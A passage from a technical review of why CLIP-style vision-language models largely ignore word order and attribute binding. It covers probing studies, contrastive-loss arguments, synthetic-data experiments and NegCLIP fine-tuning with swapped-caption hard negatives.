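The probe mentioned earlier tests word order itself. Garg and Shani trained it to tell captions like "cat on mat" from their reversals. Using 1,280 single-sentence captions, 80 for each spatial relation, they got an accuracy of 57.4% (95% range 53.5% to 61.0%). Accuracy was 55.4% without relations such as "near", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. It was slightly higher with the vector from the middle of the network than with the final one, peaking at 60.2% at layer 5.

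Garg and Shani treat this figure as an upper limit because plausibility may have helped the probe, but the design can also understate what the vector records. Even if the vector recorded perfectly that the cat is the subject and the mat is the object, the probe would still have to decide whether "cat on mat" was the original caption or the swapped one, and only knowledge of what usually lies on what would help. The colour probes avoid this problem because the caption states the colour of the cube. A comparable test for relations would train a probe for each noun to predict whether it is the subject or the object.

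Anudeep and Poddar used a joint probe on SugarCrepe, and it failed completely on swaps. They concatenated CLIP's image and caption embeddings and trained a small neural network to say whether the two matched. On swapped objects it was right 50.0% of the time, and on swapped attributes 51.5%. They conclude that these embeddings do not separate swapped captions. The other SugarCrepe categories give a reason to doubt this. The table compares the probe with the plain cosine similarity of CLIP ViT-B/32, as Garg and Shani measured it, in per cent:

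| How the false caption differs | Probe on both embeddings | CLIP's own score |
|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 58.2 | 90.6 |
| One attribute replaced | 50.0 | 80.5 |
| One relation replaced | 61.0 | 69.3 |
| Two objects swapped | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Two attributes swapped | 51.5 | 63.9 |

CLIP's score is computed from the same two embeddings and beats the probe in every row, so the embeddings contain information that the probe did not extract. The comparison slightly favours CLIP, which compared two captions while the probe judged each one separately. But the probe also had to learn from scratch how images and captions relate, and there are only 245 pairs with swapped objects, a fifth of which were used for testing, so its failure on swaps is weak evidence about the embeddings.

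### Rebuilding the caption from its vector

A probe with a fixed list of answers tests one property at a time. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tried to recover the whole caption instead. They trained T5, a pretrained language model, to reproduce about three million web captions from their text embeddings alone. They then tested it on 18,100 short descriptions, many of them deliberately odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that it could not guess them from patterns in its training data. They counted a caption as recovered only if every word was right.

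The decoder recovered 13.2% of the captions from CLIP ViT-B/32 and 28.5% from ViT-L/14. For the text-only encoder SBERT, the figure was 41.6%. An encoder that they had trained for this very purpose reached 92.9%, so one vector can hold nearly all the information in such captions. These are the shares for some types of description, in per cent:

| Type of description | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
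|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |

The absolute scores understate what the vectors contain. CLIP ViT-B/32 surely records that "a cat" mentions a cat, but the decoder tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", and an exact-match score counts this as a failure. Comparing scores between types of caption is safer. Averaged over the image-text models, the decoder recovered 34% of the captions where word order matters little and 15.8% of those where it matters more. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the failures attached attributes to the wrong nouns. Some of the decoder's output may also reflect its language training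 rather than the embedding, since a language model is more likely to write "a dog chasing a cat" than the reverse.

They then tested whether CLIP mismatches captions that the decoder can't recover, using 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "before" and "after". When the decoder got at least one of the two captions wrong, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed to choose the right caption for both photographs in 83% of cases. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed in 47%. So if a caption can't be recovered from its vector, CLIP will probably mismatch it, but it may still mismatch a recoverable one, which agrees with the colour probes.

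### Adding up word vectors

One test for bag-of-words behaviour is to check whether a phrase's embedding is the sum of its words' embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) did this in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* with 5,000 word pairs such as "bird" and "swamp". For each pair, they embedded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", then computed the cosine similarity between the joint embedding $e_{ab}$ and the sum $e_a + e_b$. The similarity averaged 0.99 for Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, and 0.79 for BERT. CLIP models scored 0.87 to 0.91 and SigLIP 2 models 0.85 to 0.93, which Zaazou and Thomas interpret as near bag-of-words behaviour.

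These scores mean less than they seem to, because CLIP's embeddings of any two such prompts are already similar. Suppose the encoder ignored the second word altogether, so that $e_{ab} = e_a$. With $c = e_a \cdot e_b$ for the similarity of the two single-word prompts, the measure would be

$$\frac{e_a \cdot (e_a + e_b)}{\lVert e_a + e_b \rVert} = \frac{1 + c}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

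The last column of the table applies this formula to the average similarities that Zaazou and Thomas report:

| Text encoder | Similarity of the two words | Phrase against the sum | If the phrase ignored one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

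Only Word2Vec clearly scores above the last column. An encoder that dropped "swamp" would have scored as high as CLIP did, so CLIP's 0.90 is poor evidence that it represents a prompt as the sum of its words. The prompts are also lists of two nouns with no verb or preposition, and a sum would be a sensible way to represent a list anyway. Part of the gap between CLIP and BERT may come from the prompts, since BERT got the words without "a photo of a".

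### Grammar in the word vectors

The sentence vector draws on the vectors of the individual words, so structure might already be missing there. Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Syntax*, looked for it with a probe that reconstructs a sentence's dependency tree. In such a tree, each word depends on another. In "a cat chases a dog", for example, "dog" depends on "chases" as its object. The probe predicts each word's grammatical function from its vector, and it learns a projection in which words that are close in the tree are close together. The score is the share of words for which the probe finds both the right parent and the right function. The results in per cent, at the input, in the middle and at the end of the network, were:

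| Text encoder | Input | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM | 34.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |

The scores of RoBERTa and MiniLM, which are text-only language models, roughly doubled by the middle layer, while CLIP's fell from the first layer to the last. Larger CLIP models and those trained on more data ended no higher, at 14.6% to 17.5%. FLAVA was also trained with a contrastive loss, but it had to predict hidden words too, which probably explains its better score. Sentence-MiniLM, a version of MiniLM retrained to produce one vector per sentence, lost most of its advantage in the last layer. The drop therefore seems to come with training for a single summary vector, even without images.

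All models scored slightly lower on nonsense sentences with normal grammar (14.8% for CLIP at the last layer), so the probe's results depend mostly on grammar, not on which words tend to occur together.

Two features of CLIP's architecture make the comparison with RoBERTa less even. First, CLIP's matching score uses only the end marker's vector from the last layer, so training never shaped the words' own last-layer vectors. The middle-layer figure of 26.3% is therefore more informative than the last-layer figure of 17.3%. Second, CLIP's attention is one-way, so the vector for "the" contains nothing about the noun that follows. At layer 6, the probe attached articles and similar words to the right parent 18.1% of the time for CLIP and 84.0% for RoBERTa. One-way attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because two CLIP variants with two-way text encoders also ended at about 15%.

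### Why colours and relations give different results

Colour probes recover nearly everything from CLIP's embeddings, and relation probes recover little. Part of the contrast lies in the captions, and Garg and Shani measured how large that part is by repeating their test with other kinds of caption. These are the scores on one split of the data:

| Captions | Colour, CLIP | Colour, word counts | Relation, CLIP | Relation, word counts |
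|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five template sentences | 0.292 | 0.359 | 0.066 | 0.359 |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 0.370 | 0.427 | 0.065 | 0.438 |
| Short descriptions written by people | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.938 |
| Only the altered sentence | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.487 | 0.938 |

With a single sentence, CLIP keeps 52% of the signal that word counts carry about relations, compared with 18% for the longer captions. Much of the loss in the main result therefore comes from encoding several sentences in one vector. Colours lose much less, with CLIP keeping 81% of the word-count signal in the long captions and 98% in the single sentences. The probe and the captions are the same for both, so the remaining gap must come from how CLIP treats the two kinds of word. Length alone does not harm colours much in the other study either, where the text probes still worked with ten objects.

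The size of the vocabulary also matters. CLEVR has 3 shapes and 8 colours, which make only 24 phrases like "red cube", all of which occurred in the probes' training data. The probes could succeed even if an embedding recorded only which of these 24 phrases are present, as a bag of phrases instead of a bag of words. Kamath and colleagues' descriptions use a much wider range of nouns, and their decoder had to produce every word. It recovered descriptions like "an orange cat and a brown dog" only 23.6% of the time from the same ViT-L/14 that gave 100% with colour probes.

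Koishigarina and colleagues found a similar limit in LABCLIP. They used other researchers' earlier version of the two-object test, in which some pairs, such as "brown cube", never occur in training. LABCLIP scored 1.3%, and a CLIP model with all its weights fine-tuned scored 0.25%. When every pair occurred in training and only the combinations of two objects were new, LABCLIP scored 94.3%. Koishigarina and colleagues attribute the failure to the reduced variety of the training data. The embeddings thus record which colour goes with which shape, but a linear map can extract this only for pairs that occurred in training.

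## Why contrastive training does not require word order

CLIP's architecture allows the model to use word order, so training must be largely why CLIP uses it so little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. If no other caption in a training batch has the same words as the right one, the model can pick out the right caption from its words alone, and ignoring their order is a "valid shortcut strategy".

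The core of the argument does not depend on experiments. The retrieval test with shuffled captions was offered as evidence, but it supports the explanation only indirectly because shuffling reduced CLIP's recall somewhat.

### The shortcut argument

Take a training set of images and captions, and write $B(c)$ for the bag of words of a caption $c$. Suppose that no two different captions in the set have the same bag. Then the bag identifies the caption, so there is a function $h$ that turns each bag back into the one caption it came from:

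$$h(B(c)) = c$$

Let $f$ be any text encoder, including one that uses syntax perfectly, and define a second encoder

$$g(c) = f(h(B(c)))$$

The encoder $g$ depends only on a caption's bag of words, yet $g(c) = f(c)$ for every caption $c$ in the training set. Every score $u_i \cdot v_j$ in the contrastive loss is therefore the same with $g$ as with $f$, however the batches are drawn, and so is the loss. A bag-of-words encoder can thus reach any training loss that an encoder with perfect syntax can reach.

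Suppose the training set contains "the horse is eating the grass" but not "the grass is eating the horse". Then $g$ can give these six words the embedding that $f$ gives the first sentence. It would give the reversed sentence the same embedding, which is a mistake but does not increase the training loss.

The encoder $g$ works like a lookup table, so it may need a large network, and an encoder that only averages word vectors might not match $f$. The assumption about the training set is also too strong for real data, which surely contain captions that differ only in word order, such as "a dog and a cat" and "a cat and a dog", including some pairs whose meanings differ. How much training rewards sensitivity to word order then depends on how often such captions compete in the loss.

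### How often reordered captions meet

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768. Standard training of this kind draws its batches at random, without controlling how hard the wrong captions are, as Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* Suppose a caption has exactly one reordered twin in the dataset, meaning a caption with the same words in a different order. Each time the first caption appears, 32,767 other pairs are in its batch, so the chance that the twin is among them is

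$$\frac{32{,}767}{399{,}999{,}999} \approx 0.00008$$

or about 0.008%, one appearance in 12,200. CLIP's training went through the dataset 32 times, so only about one such pair of captions in 380 would ever meet. A caption would need some 12,200 twins to meet one in an average batch.

Ignoring word order therefore adds little to the loss. When two captions with the same words in different orders (twins) appear in the same batch, a bag-of-words encoder gives them the same embedding. It can at best split the probability evenly between them, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If every caption in the dataset had one twin and the encoder made no other mistakes, the average loss would be about $0.00008 \times 0.69 \approx 0.00006$, compared with 10.4 for a model that scores all pairs alike.

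Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a more general version for a simplified contrastive loss that compares the true caption with a single false one. Let $S$ be any scoring model, and let $\bar{S}$ be the model that replaces each score with the average over all captions that have the same words. Then

$$L(\bar{S}) - L(S) \le (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}) \ln 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

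Here $\pi$ is the chance that the false caption was made by deliberately swapping words in the true one, which is zero in ordinary training. $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a randomly drawn caption happens to have the same words as the true one, which is tiny. $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the true caption's score and that of a caption with different words, and $R$ is the largest difference in score between captions with the same words for one image. The last term is negligible if $\Delta$ is much larger than $2R$.

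Lo argues that real models meet this condition because captions with swapped colours have similar embeddings, at an average distance of about 0.24 for CLIP ViT-B/32. That distance is not obviously small, since most of CLIP's image-caption similarities fall between 0 and 0.4. The distance is only an upper limit on the difference in scores, so the condition may well hold, but this measurement does not establish it.

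A second theorem concerns a model altered to give each caption the score that its swapped version had before, so that every correct choice about word order becomes an error. Under the same conditions, the loss rises by about $\pi$ times the average margin by which the original model preferred the correct caption. If $\pi$ is zero, the loss barely rises. The loss therefore does little to prevent accuracy far below chance. This alone cannot explain FLAVA's below-chance scores on ARO, because FLAVA was also trained with other objectives.

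### The lowest loss and the model that training finds

Both arguments show that a bag-of-words encoder can reach the same loss, or almost the same loss, as one that uses syntax, but not that training will produce a bag-of-words encoder. Lo points out that if the data contain any swapped captions, the best possible scorer tells them apart. Its advantage is so small that limited capacity, early stopping or other influences could outweigh it. It is still not known which of the nearly equal solutions training selects.

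CLIP did not become a strict bag of words, and one reason may be that word order can lower the loss even when it isn't needed to tell apart captions with the same words. For example, people tend to name the largest object first, so the order of the nouns can help match a caption to its image. The loss therefore gives CLIP some incentive to encode position but very little to encode who does what to whom, which fits the results on swapped captions and reordered lists.

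### Early evidence from training without word order

Radford and colleagues compared three ways of training on image-text pairs before they settled on CLIP's contrastive loss, and the most efficient one did not use word order. The first method used a transformer language model with 63 million parameters to predict the exact text from the image. The second predicted only which words the text contained. The third, the contrastive method, kept this bag-of-words encoding but trained the model to match it to the right image. They judged the methods by zero-shot classification on ImageNet, in which the model sorts photographs into categories it was not trained on by comparing them with texts such as "a photo of a dog". Predicting the bag of words was three times as efficient as predicting the exact text, and the contrastive method was another four times as efficient.

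In 2021, Tejankar and colleagues replaced the captions in contrastive training with bags of words. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who cite the experiment, this did not significantly hurt zero-shot classification.

Both experiments show that models can learn to recognise objects from unordered words. Neither shows that word order has no value for other tasks, because a category name in a fixed template never requires a model to work out how several things are related. For the same reason, the measure CLIP's developers used to compare their methods could not detect what the methods lost by discarding order.

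### Training on data with known properties

The shortcut argument predicts that a contrastive model will learn binding if its training data often require it. This is hard to test on web data, because nobody knows how often web data require binding. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, therefore trained small CLIP models from scratch on synthetic data that they could change one property at a time.

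Each image shows one or two handwritten digits on a black grid. The digits vary in colour, size, thickness, rotation, swelling and fractures, which gives 504 possible combinations. A caption might be "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". The model had to choose between the true caption and one in which a single attribute was swapped between the digits, such as "small blue 7 and large yellow 4", so chance accuracy was 50%. Gurung and colleagues counted only the images for which the model recognised that attribute in both digits, so a failure to detect a colour did not count as a failure to bind it.

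They varied four properties of the training data and estimated realistic values by annotating 100 image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a web dataset. The table gives the realistic and most favourable value of each property. The last column gives the accuracy when that property had its realistic value and the other three had their most favourable values, averaged here over the six attributes.

| Property of the training data | Favourable | Realistic | Accuracy with only this property realistic, per cent |
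|---|---|---|---|
| Images that show two objects | 100% | 95% | 81.6 |
| Captions that name both objects | 100% | 60% | 83.9 |
| Attributes mentioned per object | 3.5 | 0.57 | 55.2 |
| Images with a salient object | 0% | 90% | 57.4 |

Average accuracy was 82.8% when all four properties were favourable and 51.9%, about chance, when all four were realistic. Making either of the last two properties realistic is enough to remove most of the binding.

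In this dataset, the salient object, meaning the one that stands out, sits in the centre of the image, and the caption always mentions it and puts it first. A model can then match most captions to images by representing the salient object and largely ignoring the other object. Gurung and colleagues identify this bias as a likely key factor in real data, although in their own table the small number of attributes is slightly more harmful.

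Accuracy rose until captions mentioned about 3.5 attributes per object, then fell. Binding is unnecessary when there are hardly any attributes, because there is nothing to bind, and when there are very many, because the words alone fit only one image in the batch, as the shortcut argument implies. By a rough calculation, this dataset requires binding much more often than web data do. If a caption gives only the two digits and their colours, about one random two-digit image in 2,450 contains the same digits with the colours exchanged. A batch of 16 would include such an image 0.6% of the time, about 75 times as often as a CLIP batch includes a caption's single twin. Each further attribute in the caption makes such images rarer.

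Colour was the clearest example of this. It was easy to recognise but hard to bind, which Gurung and colleagues attribute to its seven possible values, more than any other attribute. Knowing that an image contains a green 6 already rules out most other images. Raising the average number of attributes from 1.8 to 3.5 increased accuracy for colour from 70% to 95%, but changed accuracy for size and thickness by less than two points.

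The same trends appeared in tests with combinations the models had never seen, such as a red 3, so memorised combinations do not explain them. The experiment is still far from describing CLIP, because it covers attributes and not relations, uses templated captions, and takes its realistic values from 100 examples. But it shows that a dual encoder trained with the ordinary contrastive loss can learn to bind attributes to objects, and that the training data can determine whether it does.

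Gurung and colleagues also added swapped captions to the realistic data as hard negatives. Average accuracy rose to 67%, well below the 83% reached with favourable data and no hard negatives.

### A proof that CLIP cannot bind

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the geometry of CLIP's embeddings instead. They argue that no set of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can both represent which objects are in a picture and bind attributes to them, and that retraining or fine-tuning CLIP therefore cannot solve the problem.

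Write $i(x)$ for the embedding of a picture of an object $x$, such as a car. A picture of a car and a dog should match the captions "car" and "dog" better than captions that name absent things. Kang and colleagues look for the embedding that best achieves this, by maximising its similarity to the two objects that are present and minimising its similarity to all the others. They assume that the vectors of all objects add up to about zero. The best embedding then points in the direction of the sum:

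$$i(x, y) = \frac{i(x) + i(y)}{\lVert i(x) + i(y) \rVert}$$

Next they treat an attribute as a small change to the object's vector. If $t(a)$ is the text embedding of an attribute $a$, such as "red", a red car has the embedding

$$i(x_a) = (1 - \delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a)$$

where $\delta$ is small, and $p$ is the same for the dog as for the car if neither is more closely associated with red. With $q$ as the corresponding weight for a second attribute $b$, such as "blue", the picture of a red car and a blue dog has an embedding proportional to

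$$(1 - \delta)\,(i(x) + i(y)) + p\, t(a) + q\, t(b)$$

A blue car and a red dog give the same expression, so the two pictures share one embedding and every caption scores the same with both.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on two assumptions that do not follow from the original requirements. The first is that the embedding of a picture of two objects is the sum of the objects' vectors. The requirement is only that those objects score higher than absent ones, and many other vectors satisfy it. The second, in the formula for the red car, is that "red" adds the same vector to every object, which is close to assuming that the embedding is a bag of attributes and objects.

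Lo shows that without these steps the conflict disappears. Under a reformulated version of the requirements for objects and attributes, embeddings can meet all the requirements as long as the number of objects in a scene is at most half the number of dimensions, or 256 objects for CLIP's 512 dimensions. Ranking present objects above absent ones leaves a region of permitted directions for each scene, so the red car with the blue dog and the blue car with the red dog can occupy different points in it. If every caption then gets the same vector as its picture, the correct caption scores 1 and every other caption scores less.

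This proof does not cover the spatial relations or negation that Kang and colleagues also discuss. The gap between right and wrong captions may also be minute, and a network might never learn such an arrangement. Gurung and colleagues showed that networks can learn one in a simple case. With favourable data, a larger embedding and larger batches, their trained models chose the right caption 99% of the time on average, using only the similarity of two vectors.

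Kang and colleagues propose computing the similarity between every caption token and every image patch, instead of comparing single vectors, and training a small network to turn these similarities into a score. On What's Up, which tests prepositions, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% (chance is 25%). On SugarCrepe's swapped-object test, which uses longer, natural captions, the best version scored 63.8%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP. The gains show that CLIP's individual tokens and patches hold useful information that the final score leaves out, which is compatible with either view of the single vector.

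### Sums of objects and sums of words

An embedding can be a sum and still bind, depending on what it adds up. Suppose the vector for a coloured object consists of a part for the colour, a part for the shape, and a remainder $r$ that belongs to the combination:

$$e(\text{red cube}) = e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{cube}} + r(\text{red}, \text{cube})$$

Add up the objects in "red cube and blue sphere" and subtract the sum for "blue cube and red sphere". The colour and shape parts cancel, which leaves

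$$r(\text{red}, \text{cube}) + r(\text{blue}, \text{sphere}) - r(\text{blue}, \text{cube}) - r(\text{red}, \text{sphere})$$

If the remainders are zero, as in Kang and colleagues' argument, the two scenes are indistinguishable. Otherwise, the sum encodes which colour goes with which shape.

CLIP's embeddings contain such remainders. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, then added two of these vectors to predict the embedding of a scene with both objects. For text, the sums had an $R^2$ of 0.90, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation among the embeddings, compared with 0.47 for an untrained network of the same design. For images, the $R^2$ was 0.75 to 0.78. Sums of separate colour and shape vectors reached 0.83 for text, so the remainder is small. But after the researchers subtracted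 the colour and shape parts from the text embeddings, a probe that could no longer identify colours or shapes (6% accuracy) still identified the objects 99% of the time.

The sums of object vectors are accurate enough for editing a scene's embedding. For CLEVR images, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's always gave an embedding that matched the intended new scene. This explains how linear probes can recover a cube's colour from embeddings that look so much like a bag of words.

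It does not explain why image and text then fail to match. To match, the two encoders must build the remainders in the same way, including for rare or new combinations. To find out whether CLIP follows any simple rule, the researchers trained small neural networks to predict its embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes in the scene, then tested them on objects left out of training. Once training covered over 30% of the objects, the predicted embeddings contained the right colours and shapes more than 80% of the time. They contained the right combinations far less often, and never more than 20% of the time for images. Wider networks and other kinds of predictor did no better. CLIP seems to have learned its combinations more or less one by one. This agrees with the finding that a linear map fails to match pairs such as "brown cube" that never occur in its training data.

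A failed prediction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because there may be a rule that these predictors could not find. The researchers acknowledge that their notion of complexity depends on the predictors they chose.

### Models that learn a reusable rule

The same researchers then trained dual encoders from scratch, with about 20 million parameters in each network. One network received a sequence of tokens describing a scene with up to two objects, and the other received a sequence describing a single object or property. They varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training, and tested only on scenes made entirely of objects absent from training.

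Binding generalised once the models had seen enough of the possible objects. They needed to see about half of them when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, raising coverage from 30% to 40% took accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

The embeddings of the successful models followed a simple rule that multiplies property vectors entry by entry as well as adding them. In its simplest form, for two objects with colour $a_k$ and shape $x_k$, the scene's embedding is approximately

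$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \left( u_{a_k} + u_{x_k} \right) + \sum_{k=1}^{2} v_{k,a_k} \odot v_{k,x_k}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors, $v$ also depends on the object's place in the list, and $\odot$ is the product entry by entry. A version that multiplies across both objects fitted best. Among about 500 trained models, those whose embeddings followed it most closely also tended to generalise best. The products supply the remainders of the previous section, and because the same vectors serve for every combination, a new object needs no new learning. Fitted to CLIP's embeddings, this rule recovered the colours and shapes but almost none of the combinations. The success of quadratic probes in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* points in the same direction for images, although its measurements suggest that the single summary vector of a vision transformer holds less than half of the information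 about which features belong together.

Lo's construction shows why products work. It assigns each object and each attribute a random vector of plus and minus ones, multiplies the two vectors of each pair, adds up the results and scales the sum to length one. With $k$ objects in the scene, the correct caption scores about $2/k$ higher than one with two attributes swapped. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the margin was 1.00 for two objects, 0.50 for four and 0.25 for eight.

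The margin shrinks much faster when structures are nested, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the mouse". If every level of nesting combines $b$ parts by the same rule, swapping two of the innermost parts changes the score by only $2b^{-D}$ at depth $D$. With two parts per level and CLIP's 512 dimensions, Lo estimates that the difference stays above the noise for two levels. This limit applies to a single vector built by such a rule, but not to every possible encoder. One step of the proof for vectors of finite length is still missing.

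These small models succeeded under conditions that web captions do not offer. Because there were few possible objects, training often included near misses, such as a description of a red cube as a wrong match for a scene with a red sphere and a blue cube. The training data also covered a known share of all possible objects, whereas most combinations of objects and properties never appear in web captions. The results are therefore evidence against a built-in inability to bind properties to objects, but they do not weaken the shortcut argument about CLIP's own training.

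### Whether more scale helps

The batch calculation is a reason to doubt that more data of the same kind will help. The chance of a reordered twin appearing in a batch depends on the batch size and on the share of captions in the dataset that are twins. Collecting ten times as many captions from the same sources leaves that share about the same. Larger batches raise the chance, but it starts at one in 12,200, so they would have to be enormously larger to make much difference.

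Gurung and colleagues tested the effect of batch size and model size. On realistic data, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 left average accuracy at 52%. Also raising the embedding size to 256 brought it to 59%, with 74% for rotation and 65% for size. The same two changes helped more on favourable data, which already rewarded binding, raising the average from 83% to 99%.

For released models, Lo measured how far apart the text encoders place captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". The distance limits what any image encoder can do, because for every image embedding $u$ of length one,

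$$|u \cdot (v_0 - v_1)| \le \lVert v_0 - v_1 \rVert$$

The average distance between the two captions was greater in the larger model, at 0.237 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.293 for ViT-L/14. But larger models also spread all captions further apart, so Lo compared this distance with the maximum possible given the captions' similarity to a neutral caption, "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If both captions have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - \delta$ with the neutral one, each lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it, and they can be at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. The distance was 25.3% of this maximum for ViT-B/32 and 25.9% for ViT-L/14. For three models of increasing size trained on LAION data, it was 28.7%, 28.9% and 27.0%. All 18 text encoders in the comparison fell between 25% and 35%, and the highest was NegCLIP, which had been trained on swapped captions.

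These measurements cover only text describing two objects and their colours, and a larger distance does not guarantee better choices. Across 14 models, the average distance between SugarCrepe's true and false captions had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.07). The COCO Order results agree with Lo's, since even the DataComp model with the most training data did little better than guessing.

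## Fine-tuning CLIP on reordered captions

If CLIP neglects word order because its training batches almost never contain two captions with the same words, adding such captions to the batches should fix the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO to produce NegCLIP, since they lacked the resources to train a model from scratch. UMIC, a captioning metric, had already been trained to give lower scores to captions with permuted words. But NegCLIP kept CLIP's dual encoder, and most later attempts to fix CLIP start from NegCLIP's method.

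### How NegCLIP's training works

The researchers used a parser to find two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in a caption, then swapped them. Swapping the nouns in "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" gives "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Swapping the verb phrases has the horse drinking the grass and the zebra eating the water. The researchers made up to five false versions of each caption, one for each type of element, and picked one at random in each pass through the training data. They left out captions with nothing to swap.

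They also changed how they built batches. They used CLIP to find the three most similar images for every image in COCO. Whenever they added an image to a batch, they also added one of its three neighbours, along with the neighbour's true and swapped captions. A photograph of a grazing horse might then be in the same batch as another photograph of a horse, so the word "horse" would no longer be enough to find the right caption.

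With $N$ images, a batch contains $N$ true captions and $N$ swapped ones, and the model computes an $N$ by $2N$ matrix of scores. For two images it looks like this:

| | True caption 1 | True caption 2 | Swapped caption 1 | Swapped caption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | match | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Image 2 | wrong | match | wrong | wrong |

Along each row, the model must pick the right caption out of $2N$. Down each column, it must pick the right image out of $N$, but only for the true captions, because a swapped caption has no matching image. Writing $v_j^-$ for the embedding of the swapped version of caption $j$, and keeping the notation of CLIP's ordinary loss, the new loss is

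$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j^-/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The only change is the second sum in the first denominator, but it heavily penalizes ignoring word order. A strict bag-of-words model has $v_i^- = v_i$, so its first fraction cannot exceed one half, and its loss cannot fall below $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$. By the estimate in the previous section, ignoring word order adds about 0.00006 to the loss in ordinary training.

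The model can avoid this extra loss without learning who does what to whom. A swapped caption is never the right answer for any image, so the model can learn to give lower scores to captions that sound odd, whatever the picture shows. If it lowers the cosine similarity of every odd-sounding caption by 0.05, then at $\tau = 0.01$ the true caption gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the probability of its swapped version, and almost all of the extra loss disappears. This works for a horse drinking the grass but not for a zebra eating the grass, which sounds normal, so how much a model learns about binding depends on how many of the swaps are plausible.

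### The gains and the control

To separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of extra training on COCO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, without swapped captions or neighbouring images. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned without negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Order | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Flickr30k Order | 59 | 50 | 91 |
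| ARO, relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO, attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| COCO, text Recall@1 | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| COCO, image Recall@1 | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a rise on relations from 63% to 81%, but in their table 63% is the control's score, and the released CLIP scored 59%. The control is still the better baseline for judging the negatives. NegCLIP beat it by 50 points on COCO Order, 41 on Flickr30k Order, 18 on relations and 6 on attributes. The control lacks both the swapped captions and the neighbouring images, so the gains could come from either or both.

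The largest gains came on the tests closest to the training. One of the four false captions in COCO Order shuffles the nouns and adjectives, much as NegCLIP's training captions do. NegCLIP never trained on reordered trigrams, so its 86% reflects some generalisation. But a general tendency to score odd text lower would generalise in the same way, and the blind baselines showed that it would be enough to pass this test. LABCLIP, a linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues trained on top of a frozen CLIP, also did well on COCO Order only when its training included reordered captions.

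### Left, right and behind

The 81% on relations gives every relation equal weight, and the results for single relations are very uneven. The table gives the results for ten of them, in per cent:

| Relation | Tests | CLIP | Fine-tuned without negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
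| wearing | 949 | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| in | 708 | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| above | 269 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| below | 209 | 56 | 48 | 46 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 54 | 43 |

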